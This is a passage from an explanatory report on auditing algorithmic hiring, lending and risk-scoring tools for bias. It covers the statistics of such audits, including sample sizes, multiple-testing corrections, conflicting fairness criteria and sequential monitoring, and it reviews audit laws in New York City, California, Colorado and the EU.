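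*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) objects that a cautious upper bound can mislead people who use it in later calculations. A hospital that treats an upper bound of 1.2 per cent as the expected error rate might reject a system that is safer than its staff. The paper recommends combining the new cases with what experts already know and reporting the full range of plausible rates. That is better for a hospital's own planning, but a vendor and a regulator may disagree about what was already known. They can use the simple bound without resolving that disagreement.

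### How many people it takes to see a gap

Comparing two groups usually takes more cases than checking for common errors. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a gap that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. With $n$ people in each group and selection rates $s_h$ and $s_g$, the typical size of a chance gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_h(1-s_h)+s_g(1-s_g)}{n}}$$

The measured gap must be 1.96 times this size to count as significant. But measured gaps fall below the true one about half the time, so a true gap of exactly that size would give only 50 per cent power. For 80 per cent power, the true gap has to be larger by another 0.84 times the typical chance gap, or 2.8 times in all. Solving for $n$ gives

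$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,\left[s_h(1-s_h)+s_g(1-s_g)\right]}{(s_h-s_g)^2}$$

The three tools in the table all have an impact ratio of 0.8.

| Selection rates | Gap | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 10 points | about 385 |
| 20% and 16% | 4 points | about 1,440 |
| 5% and 4% | 1 point | about 6,700 |

An employer that advances one applicant in 20 needs more than 13,000 applicants to test reliably for a gap in selection rates between groups. With 30 people in each group and selection rates of 60 and 48 per cent, an auditor would find a statistically significant gap only about 15 per cent of the time. An audit could therefore easily have missed skewed pymetrics models for small positions.

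Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that if a system rejects 30 per cent of people overall, at least six people in a group of ten must be rejected before the disparity is significant. If the system rejects 90 per cent, even a group in which everyone is rejected needs at least 35 members. This makes very selective employers the hardest to check from selection rates.

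An audit can detect a gap without measuring it precisely. Suppose an auditor has 385 people in each group and measures selection rates of 50 and 40 per cent. The gap is then 10 points, with a margin of error of 7 points, and the impact ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.94. The auditor can conclude that the rates differ, but not that the tool fails the four-fifths rule. An employer would learn much more from an audit report that gave this range than from one that gave only a verdict of "fail".

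Verdicts near a threshold can depend on how a computer does its arithmetic. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran the same models under different numerical settings and checked whether each still passed a limit of 0.05. Six of the 17 pass-fail verdicts whose margin of error included the limit changed, while none of the other 43 did. Many of the verdicts used the same people's records, so they are not 60 independent tests, but the contrast is still a good reason to treat a narrow pass as undecided.

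### Testing many jobs

A test at the usual significance level has about a 5 per cent chance of flagging a fair model. If a vendor has 20 models that all treat men and women alike, the chance that at least one fails is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64 per cent. A journalist who tested all 20 and reported only the failure would be accusing a fair model of bias.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. It makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also misses many real gaps. Bommasani and colleagues used a milder method, the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which allows some false alarms but limits their share of all alarms. It uses each test's p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one measured if the system treats the groups alike. A $z$ of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.

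To apply it, the auditor sorts the p-values of $m$ tests from smallest to largest and compares the $k$th with a cut-off of $0.05k/m$. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is no larger than its cut-off, and flags that job and every job earlier in the list. The table shows the six smallest p-values from an invented audit of ten jobs.

| Place | p-value | Cut-off | Flagged without correction | Flagged with correction |
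|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.025 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.030 | Yes | No |

The Bonferroni cut-off would be 0.005 for every job, so only the first would be flagged. With independent tests, the Benjamini-Hochberg method keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged jobs at or below 5 per cent.

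In the pymetrics records, the correction cut the number of positions flagged for adverse impact against Hispanic applicants from 46 to six, but most of those flagged for adverse impact against Black applicants remained. The evidence of adverse impact in individual positions was therefore stronger for Black applicants, although some of the 40 flags removed for Hispanic applicants may have reflected real adverse impact.

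Whether to correct for multiple tests depends on what the auditor wants to know. A vendor that searches its whole catalogue for problems should correct, or it will waste time on false alarms. An employer that examines one job because of a complaint has run only one test, so it has nothing to correct for. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue that uncorrected results may be as relevant to enforcement as corrected ones, because an agency can choose to investigate particular employers.

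### Combinations of groups

An auditor who tests race and sex separately can miss severe discrimination against people defined by both. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes an extreme case in which a system selects every Black man and every white woman and nobody else. If the four groups are equally large, the system selects half of each race and half of each sex, so separate tests show no disparity.

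| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White applicants | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All applicants | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The impact ratio is 1 for race and 1 for sex, yet no Black woman can succeed. Kearns and colleagues found less extreme cases when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later experiments showed that common techniques for making models fair to groups defined by one trait often left substantial gaps between groups defined by a combination of traits.

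Testing every combination of traits is difficult because the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 applicants spread evenly would put only about ten people in each. Ferrara and colleagues' limits then apply. If the system rejects half of all applicants, at least nine people in a group of ten must be rejected before the disparity is statistically significant.

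Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, so a gap of 50 percentage points in a group that makes up 1 per cent of applicants counts as only half a point. This weighting allows reliable estimates from a manageable amount of data, but Ferrara and colleagues cite the objection that it may leave small groups unprotected even when the system treats them very badly. They prefer to give each group a test suited to its size and accept that some groups will be too small to support a conclusion. Their approach is more open about the limits of the data, but it doesn't protect members of those groups either.

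Computing time also limits audits. Kearns and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions about computing, that no fast method can be guaranteed to find the worst-treated combination of traits in every case. Ordinary learning algorithms often find badly treated groups anyway, and the team used them to search for unfairness across groups defined by 18 traits in a dataset on communities and crime.

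A search like this needs a limit on which groups count. An auditor who defines groups after seeing the errors can find any imperfect model unfair, because the people it misjudged can be counted as a group. An auditor should therefore list the combinations in advance or confirm a suspicious one on new applicants.

### When fairness standards conflict

More data doesn't help when two standards of fairness can't both be met. The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica correctly reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk score. The vendor, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk score was equally likely to be right for both groups.

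*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that a tool whose scores were equally reliable for both groups had to produce unequal error rates here, because 51 per cent of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39 per cent of white defendants. Call the share who reoffend the base rate, $b$. Let $v$ be the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend, and $t$ the true positive rate, the share of reoffenders the tool flags.

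Out of $N$ people, $bN$ reoffend and the tool correctly flags $tbN$ of them. For every correct flag there are $(1-v)/v$ wrong ones, so the tool wrongly flags $tbN(1-v)/v$ people. Dividing by the $(1-b)N$ people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

$$f = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot t$$

If two groups have the same $v$ and $t$ but different $b$, their $f$ must also differ, unless the tool makes no wrong flags or no correct ones. The same arithmetic applies to a lender that rejects applicants it expects to default. The table uses two invented groups of 1,000 people, with $v=0.8$ and $t=0.6$ for both.

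| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would default and flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Would repay but flagged | 75 | 30 |
| Flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 3.75% |

A reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be turned down as one in group B. The lender could lower group A's false positive rate to group B's 3.75 per cent, but the groups would then differ on another measure. If the model became more accurate for group A and still caught 60 per cent of its defaulters, 94 per cent of its flags in that group would be right, against 80 per cent in group B. If the lender instead flagged fewer people in group A and kept 80 per cent of the flags right, it would catch only 15 per cent of that group's defaulters.

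Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that have not yet been turned into decisions. They asked for calibration in each group, equal average scores for people in both groups who have the outcome, and equal average scores for those who don't. Call those two averages $x$ and $y$. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so

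$$b\,x + (1-b)\,y = b$$

This has to hold for both groups with the same $x$ and $y$. If the base rates differ, the only solution is $x=1$ and $y=0$, which means perfect prediction. So the three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately satisfying all three requires data close to one of those two cases.

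A model can also pass a test of selection rates and fail a test of error rates, or the reverse. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, trained models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and allowed a gap of up to 5 percentage points between men and women. One model, which they trained to equalise selection rates, predicted high incomes for men and women at rates only 0.4 points apart. Among people who did have a high income, the gap in correct predictions was 32.3 points. Another model failed on selection rates, with a gap of 8.2 points, but passed on correct predictions, with a gap of 0.1 points.

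Choosing a fairness standard is a policy decision, which the auditor has to state. The choice need not be arbitrary, even though an auditor can often find a standard that any given system fails. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to say how to resolve the conflict between standards, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. For a programme that offers nurses to sick patients, it seems most important that the same score mean the same need. When a wrong flag denies someone a loan or their freedom, false positives deserve more weight.

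A company could abuse this freedom by choosing whichever standard its product passes. The auditor can make that harder by recording who chose the standard and why before anyone sees the results, and by publishing the other measures too. The auditor should also question the base rates. COMPAS data, for example, record new arrests. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

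### Checking a live system again and again

Monitoring creates a version of the multiple-testing problem. An auditor who tests a fair system on each month's new applicants, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the auditor adds the new cases to the old ones before each test, that chance grows more slowly because the tests share data, but it still grows. The traditional remedy is to fix the sample size in advance and test only once, but then a harmful system keeps running until the sample is complete.

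Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that an auditor can check after every decision. Imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets that a hiring tool favours group A. Each round, the tool assesses one randomly chosen applicant from each group. Before seeing the results, the sceptic stakes a share $\lambda$ of their money. If the tool advances only the applicant from A, their money grows by that share. If it advances only the one from B, they lose that share, and otherwise nothing changes. With $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ equal to 1 for an applicant the tool advances and 0 for one it rejects, the sceptic's wealth $K$ after round $i$ is

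$$K_i = K_{i-1}\,\left[1+\lambda_i\,(Y_A - Y_B)\right]$$

If the tool selects both groups at the same rate, wins and losses are equally likely, so the sceptic's average wealth stays at $1 whatever they stake. Suppose they stop if they reach $20, and let $q$ be the chance that they do. Their average wealth is then at least $20q$, but it can't exceed $1, so $q$ is at most 5 per cent however long they play. An auditor who declares the tool unfair when the imaginary wealth reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm.

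If the tool is unfair, the sceptic's money tends to grow. With selection rates of 50 and 30 per cent, the tool advances only the applicant from A in 35 per cent of rounds and only the applicant from B in 15 per cent. The best constant stake is 0.4, and the sceptic would typically reach $20 after about 73 pairs. With rates of 50 and 40 per cent, it would take about 300 pairs. A real auditor doesn't know the best stake in advance, so Chugg and colleagues adjust it after each round, and reaching $20 takes longer. Their method can also bet on either group.

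In experiments on credit, census and insurance data, repeated conventional tests without correction caught an unfair model sooner than the betting method in only a few cases. In those cases, they also raised false alarms about a fair model more than half the time. A strict correction usually prevented the false alarms but made the tests slower than betting. The betting method also detected a model that became unfair after 400 rounds, but it is not guaranteed to catch a gap that opens only briefly.

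An auditor may want to tolerate a small gap. Chugg and colleagues allow for this by subtracting the tolerance from the sceptic's winnings, and the number of cases needed then depends on how far the true gap exceeds the tolerance. Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested a different sequential method that can also clear a model. With a tolerance of 5 points, it correctly failed a model with a gap of 17.2 points after 191 decisions on average. For a gap of 9.2 points, it needed 2,349 decisions, and a quarter of the runs ended without a verdict. For a gap of 7.5 points in correct predictions for high earners, 80 per cent of the runs were inconclusive. The method lacks the exact guarantee that the betting method has, and it wrongly failed one acceptable model in two of 20 runs.

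Dashboards that update after every decision need a similar guarantee. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built some monitors with error bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, and others with weaker bounds that hold only for each time taken alone. A deployer who watches the second kind and reacts to the worst day of the year will see more false alarms than the stated error rate suggests.

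Even a continuous monitor cannot measure error rates until outcomes are known. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) replayed the COMPAS records in date order. The monitor could not estimate error rates for the first two years, because it took that long to establish who had not reoffended. It then detected unequal false positive rates in less than a month. A hiring monitor that uses only selection rates doesn't have this delay.

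Newer methods also try to distinguish kinds of change. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) studies models that predict which US homeowners will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, so a model's predictions are too low even if it still ranks borrowers as well as before. Xu therefore monitors the total number of early repayments separately from the link between scores and early repayment. The monitor for that link takes each month's total as given and looks only at which borrowers repaid early.

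On data from 2016 to 2025, the first monitor crossed the threshold of 20 in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one frozen in 2015. The second monitor never crossed the same threshold for either model. A lender could respond to that pattern by adjusting the overall level of the predictions. But a more sensitive rule, with a weaker guarantee against false alarms, signaled in April 2018 that the frozen model's scores had become less informative. The lack of a crossing on the second monitor therefore showed only that the link had not clearly fallen below Xu's limit.

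### From a gap to its cause

Suppose an auditor has enough cases, has corrected for multiple tests and has fixed the standard in advance. They find that an employer's tool advances 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women. The gap is real, but many processes could have produced it.

In one version of the story, the tool advances 50 per cent of applicants who hold a certain certificate and 10 per cent of those who don't, regardless of sex. Half of the men and a quarter of the women hold it. The selection rates are then

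$$0.5\times 0.5 + 0.5\times 0.1 = 0.30 \qquad 0.25\times 0.5 + 0.75\times 0.1 = 0.20$$

Suppose a hiring tool selects men more often than women, but the gap disappears when the auditor compares people with the same certificate. Changing the name on a CV would also have no effect. The log could contain the same numbers whether or not the employer has a good reason to use the certificate. It has one if the certificate shows that someone can operate a dangerous machine safely. But if the employer awards the certificate, and its managers have mostly put men forward for the course, the tool passes on their earlier discrimination. Controlling for the certificate then hides that discrimination.

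Kareem and Çeliktaş simulated lending in which sex affected approval only through debts and credit scores, which they had classed as acceptable. The simulation approved 32.1 per cent of men and 25.5 per cent of women. In a second version, they added a penalty for applicants over 55, which they classed as hidden sex discrimination, and the rates were 30.6 and 20.9 per cent. Their equations do not link age to sex, so the second version is a doubtful model of discrimination by proxy. But nobody could tell from either pair of approval rates which rules had produced it.

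Equal selection rates don't show what caused them either. If women in the example above were better qualified in some other way, but the tool marked them down for being women, the two effects could cancel out and leave no gap. A matched test would catch the penalty. To judge the certificate, the auditor would have to find out how people came to hold it and whether it predicts good work, and neither is in the tool's log.

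## Studies of how audit laws work in practice

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial machine learning software. The city council passed it in November 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. Employers have to post the audit results online, including gaps between groups, but don't have to find out what causes the gaps. Because the results are public, researchers have been able to check how the law works, and most of their findings are discouraging.

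### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using a covered tool to screen job candidates, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, tell them which characteristics the tool assesses, and let them request a different selection process.

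The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The city's rules include a sample audit that gives these figures for race and ethnicity.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49% | 0.95 |
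| Two or more races | 213 | 96 | 45% | 0.87 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 119 | 52 | 44% | 0.85 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 44% | 0.85 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |

Every group in the table passes the four-fifths rule. The gap between Black and white applicants is unlikely to be due to chance ($z = 2.6$), but the rules don't require the auditor to calculate $z$. The sample also combines applicants to several employers, and this kind of pooling hid the skewed positions in the pymetrics records.

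According to a note under the sample tables, the calculations exclude another 250 people whom the tool assessed but whose sex or race was unknown. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and the white selection rate stayed the same, the ratio for Black applicants would be $(170/412)/(412/797)$, or 0.798, and the tool would fail.

Only one ratio in the sample, the 0.79 for Native American women, is below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of the 17, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor could also have excluded them, because the rules allow this for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

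If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a disparity in who the employer selects. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and 500 in each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and 130 of them come from one group and 70 from the other, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.54.

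The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although rejected applicants can still sue.

### Which tools it covers

The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

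The law covers a tool if its score counts for 40 per cent of an employer's decision, and experience and an interview count for 30 per cent each. If the employer raises the interview to 40 per cent and lowers experience to 20, the score no longer outweighs every other criterion, and the employer can argue that it needs no audit. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) pointed this out soon after the city published its final rules.

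The weight an employer officially gives a tool may be a poor measure of the tool's influence. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment were free to ignore the tool's advice, yet they reproduced its bias almost exactly. An employer could believe that its recruiters treat a score as one factor among several when the score in fact determines most of their decisions. An auditor could check this from override rates, but the employer decides whether the law applies before an auditor is involved.

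The definition was a political compromise. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, quotes someone who worked with companies preparing for audits and who blamed the narrower scope on "quite heavy" lobbying by large employment companies. An earlier draft also placed the duty on vendors, but the final law places it on employers and employment agencies.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

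Lucas Wright and colleagues ran the main study of compliance, *Null Compliance* (2024). They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

The students found no posted audit for more than 95 per cent of these employers, but the study can't show how many of them broke the law. An employer without a posted audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may have posted an audit that the students didn't find, or it may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

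Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some New York employers were avoiding AI hiring tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. The effect on applicants depends on how those employers chose people instead, which nobody has measured.

Employers' discretion also makes the posted audits look better than they should. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites Wright's finding that 96 per cent of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were above 0.8. But an employer that gets a bad result can stop using the tool, or decide that the law never applied, instead of posting it. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 fail the four-fifths rule. If all 60 that pass post their results but only four that fail do, 94 per cent of the posted audits will be passes. Nobody knows how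 often employers hold back bad results, so the published ratios can't show how common skewed tools are.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the two percentages can't be used to work out how many companies broke it.

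Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching for audits because they knew of no public list kept by the city. A job applicant is unlikely to have more success. Some employers posted each new report at the same web address as the previous year's, which erased the only public record of how the tool had changed.

They also found faults in the audits. Many lacked demographic data. Gerchick and colleagues show that tools which appear to satisfy the four-fifths rule could often fail it once the missing applicants are taken into account, as in the city's own sample. Some auditors relied on "test data", which doesn't come from employers' use of the tool. A tool can pass on test data and fail on real applicants, much as pymetrics' models passed on a reference group.

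### What the auditors said

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the research group Data & Society interviewed people who carried out these audits or knew how the city had drafted the law. The group was small (the report gives 17 interviewees in one place and 15 in another), and auditors have a commercial interest in how such laws work, but the interviewees saw things that outsiders couldn't.

Auditors most often complained that they had trouble getting the records they needed, even though the law requires employers to have an audit. They also lacked agreed standards for their role, including on whether they should only calculate the required ratios or also advise clients on how to fix problems.

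Groves concludes that the law failed to create a robust system of independent audits that made hiring fairer. She blames its narrow definition, its weak enforcement and its reliance on the faulty assumption that publishing a bad result is enough to change what a company does. For that to happen, applicants would have to find the audit, understand it and be free to apply elsewhere, and few job seekers are in that position.

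According to the interviews, the law also had some benefits. It gave auditors one standard test, and auditors reported that the law had led some companies to adopt wider checks on their AI systems. One interviewee described the law as a flawed first attempt that had to come before better ones.

### Enforcement

The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could in theory owe $546,500.

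The New York State Comptroller examined how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the city's AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

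Complaints are a poor way to find violations. An applicant who gets no notice usually doesn't know that a tool was involved, so the employers that ignore the law most completely are the least likely to attract a complaint. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, and the consultancy expects more structured enforcement. But better enforcement won't affect employers that have arranged to fall outside the law's definition.

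### Who audits, and which audits change anything

Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini studied the algorithm auditing profession in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). They listed 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or was closely related to algorithm audits, received survey answers from 152 people and interviewed ten industry leaders. They found no widely used standards for audits, so outsiders could hardly verify a company's claim that its product had passed one.

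Their recommendations include mandatory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, notice to the people affected, and a formal way to evaluate auditors, possibly through accreditation. When the paper appeared, Local Law 144 was already moving toward the first three but did much less about evaluating auditors.

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, examined which audits lead to changes such as a product recall, a redesign, a new company policy or a government ban. They collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and reviewed work by journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. Only some of the audits led to such changes.

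The academic sample came mostly from computing conferences, and the search left out general journals such as *Science*, which published Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the cost-based health model. The model's manufacturer then worked with them on a better prediction target. So the sample may miss some of the most influential audits. It is also hard to show that an audit caused a change that a company might have made anyway.

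Birhane and colleagues call auditors internal if they have a contract with the company they examine, and external if they don't. Under this definition, an outside firm that an employer hires to satisfy Local Law 144 is an internal auditor, even if the city uses a different term. Companies may retaliate against external auditors.

### Can a paid audit do harm?

Critics argue that a paid audit can be worse than none, because it can give a company credibility it hasn't earned. Gerchick and colleagues give some evidence of this. News outlets said Local Law 144 would make companies prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", and employers and vendors have also presented the audits as fuller evaluations than they are. But the required figures don't cover age, disability or pregnancy, and even for race and sex they don't show whether the tool predicts good work. An applicant who reads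 that a tool "passed" its audit may decide not to complain.

One response is to accredit auditors. The city already bars auditors who helped develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the vendor or employer. Accreditation would add a check on competence, and auditors who approved bad work could lose the right to practise. They would still have an incentive to please paying clients, as financial auditors do after more than a century of regulation.

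Fixed standards would make it harder for a company to choose a measure that favours it, but the fixed standard in Local Law 144 is part of the problem. Every auditor has to calculate the same ratios, so they can all miss the same things, including a disparity between one job and another or at the score an employer uses as its cut-off.

There is better evidence for giving outside researchers access. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the weaknesses of the posted audits only because the law made employers publish something, and Bommasani and colleagues found disparities in the pymetrics records that paid audits of the same vendor had not reported. Neither group had to satisfy a client. A law could require employers to deposit their audits in a public archive, with results for each job and a count of the missing applicants. Access to the underlying records would require privacy safeguards,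 and most vendors are unlikely to grant it unless a law compels them.

### California's laws on auditors

New York created demand for audits but did little to regulate auditors. On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors but don't require employers, lenders or hospitals to commission audits. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes the laws as a framework for independent audits.

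The first law regulates auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered" audit. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

Registered auditors may not examine their own work or have an interest in the client that would compromise their judgment, although they may accept reasonable pay. Their reports must describe any gaps in the evidence or access they had, which is an improvement on New York's tables of ratios. But the report goes to the company that paid for it, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

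Legislators also weakened one of the independence rules. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so they can still hope for an offer once it ends.

The second law, SB 813, lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria. A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. The scheme is voluntary for companies, according to both the law and a California State Senate press release.

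An early draft of SB 813 would have given audits much more legal weight than the final law does. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a developer sued for injury or property damage would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its system. The injured person would have had to rebut that presumption. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to such a case but not conclusive. That change is sensible, given how much the posted New York audits leave out.

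The dispute over the laws was mostly about timing. At a hearing on AB 1405, reported by Citizen Portal, the head of the Transparency Coalition compared registered auditors to the accountants who check companies' financial statements. A witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because no objective standards exist for judging an auditor's work, and warned that a registry without them would create distrust. The audit firm BABL AI supported registration, which could help established firms like itself win business.

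After the signing, Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both measures. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that California would create its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. The Chamber's criticism has some merit, since the state can list an auditor without showing that the auditor is competent. But standards may develop faster if auditors have to publish their methods, as the registry will require. The state also has more than two years to prepare.

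### California's rules for employers and doctors

Other California regulations, in force since October 2025, apply employment discrimination law to employers that use these systems and require them to keep the related records for four years. An employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, can count as evidence in a discrimination case. This gives employers a reason to have an independent audit, although the regulations don't require one. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) summarizes the regulators' message that an employer remains liable for a discriminatory decision even if software made it.

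On 30 September 2026, Newsom signed more laws, listed in the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). One forbids employers to rely only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. Others protect doctors' right to use their own judgment when AI is involved in a patient's care, and require developers of clinical decision tools to take reasonable steps against known or predictable bias.

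The rule on dismissals bars a system from deciding alone, but a manager who approves every recommendation in a few seconds might still satisfy it. Whether the rule protects workers will depend on whether courts accept a person's name on the decision or require evidence that the person considered the case.

### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering systems that help decide on jobs, loans, health care and other important matters. As passed, it required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against discrimination. Deployers also had to assess each system's impact every year, tell people when a system was involved, and let them appeal an adverse decision, with human review where possible. The law did not require an independent audit. In August 2025, the legislature postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026 to allow time for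 revisions.

The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, treats most hiring and credit-scoring systems as high-risk. The provider has to manage risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documents and design the system so that it keeps logs and a person can oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider has to show that it meets these requirements. Providers of hiring and credit tools normally assess this themselves, while many medical devices that use AI need approval from an outside body. Deployers have to monitor the system, assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months.

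The duties for hiring and credit systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The Colorado and European timetables have both been unstable, so a company should check the official text before relying on any of these dates.

Both laws are broader than New York's, and an employer can't escape them by giving a score slightly less weight. But they rely mainly on companies' own assessments, so if a company overlooks a fault in its system, there is no guarantee that anyone else will look for it.

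### The dispute over unequal outcomes

The impact ratio matters in US law because of disparate impact, the principle that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. The federal government is now withdrawing its support for this principle. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. In 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion and the EEOC voted to rescind its guidelines. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from its equal credit opportunity rules.

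Opponents of disparate impact argue, as the Justice Department did about the guidelines, that fear of a lawsuit pushes employers to discriminate by race. The city of New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate would have been promoted, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ricci v. DeStefano* in favour of the mostly white firefighters who had done well on it. Opponents add that a gap may come from differences in schooling or experience that the employer did not cause and can't repair.

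Supporters of disparate-impact liability point to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 Supreme Court case that established it. The company required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs, which excluded far more Black than white workers, and it had not shown that either requirement measured ability to do the work. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991. Supporters also argue that a rule against intentional discrimination is poorly suited to software, because a model has no intentions and its developer may never have looked at the results by race.

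The two sides disagree most directly about how a company should respond to a gap. An auditor might retrain a model with a penalty for disparity and find a version that is equally accurate and less skewed. Opponents can object that a company adopting it would be choosing a model for its racial results. Supporters can answer that the new model applies the same rule to every applicant and does not use race as an input.

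The opponents argue persuasively against treating 0.8 as a quota, since a valid test can easily fall below it. Their argument is much weaker when nobody has checked whether a tool predicts good work. The business necessity defence was designed to separate these cases, and an employer with good evidence about its tool can use it. But collecting that evidence costs money, and a small employer may prefer to settle or to drop a useful test.

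If disparate impact liability ended, matched tests would remain strong evidence in court, but selection rates would count for much less. Applicants would probably struggle to challenge the disparities in the pymetrics records, because the models that produced them never received an applicant's race. But private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII, and state laws remain in force.

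### *Mobley v. Workday*

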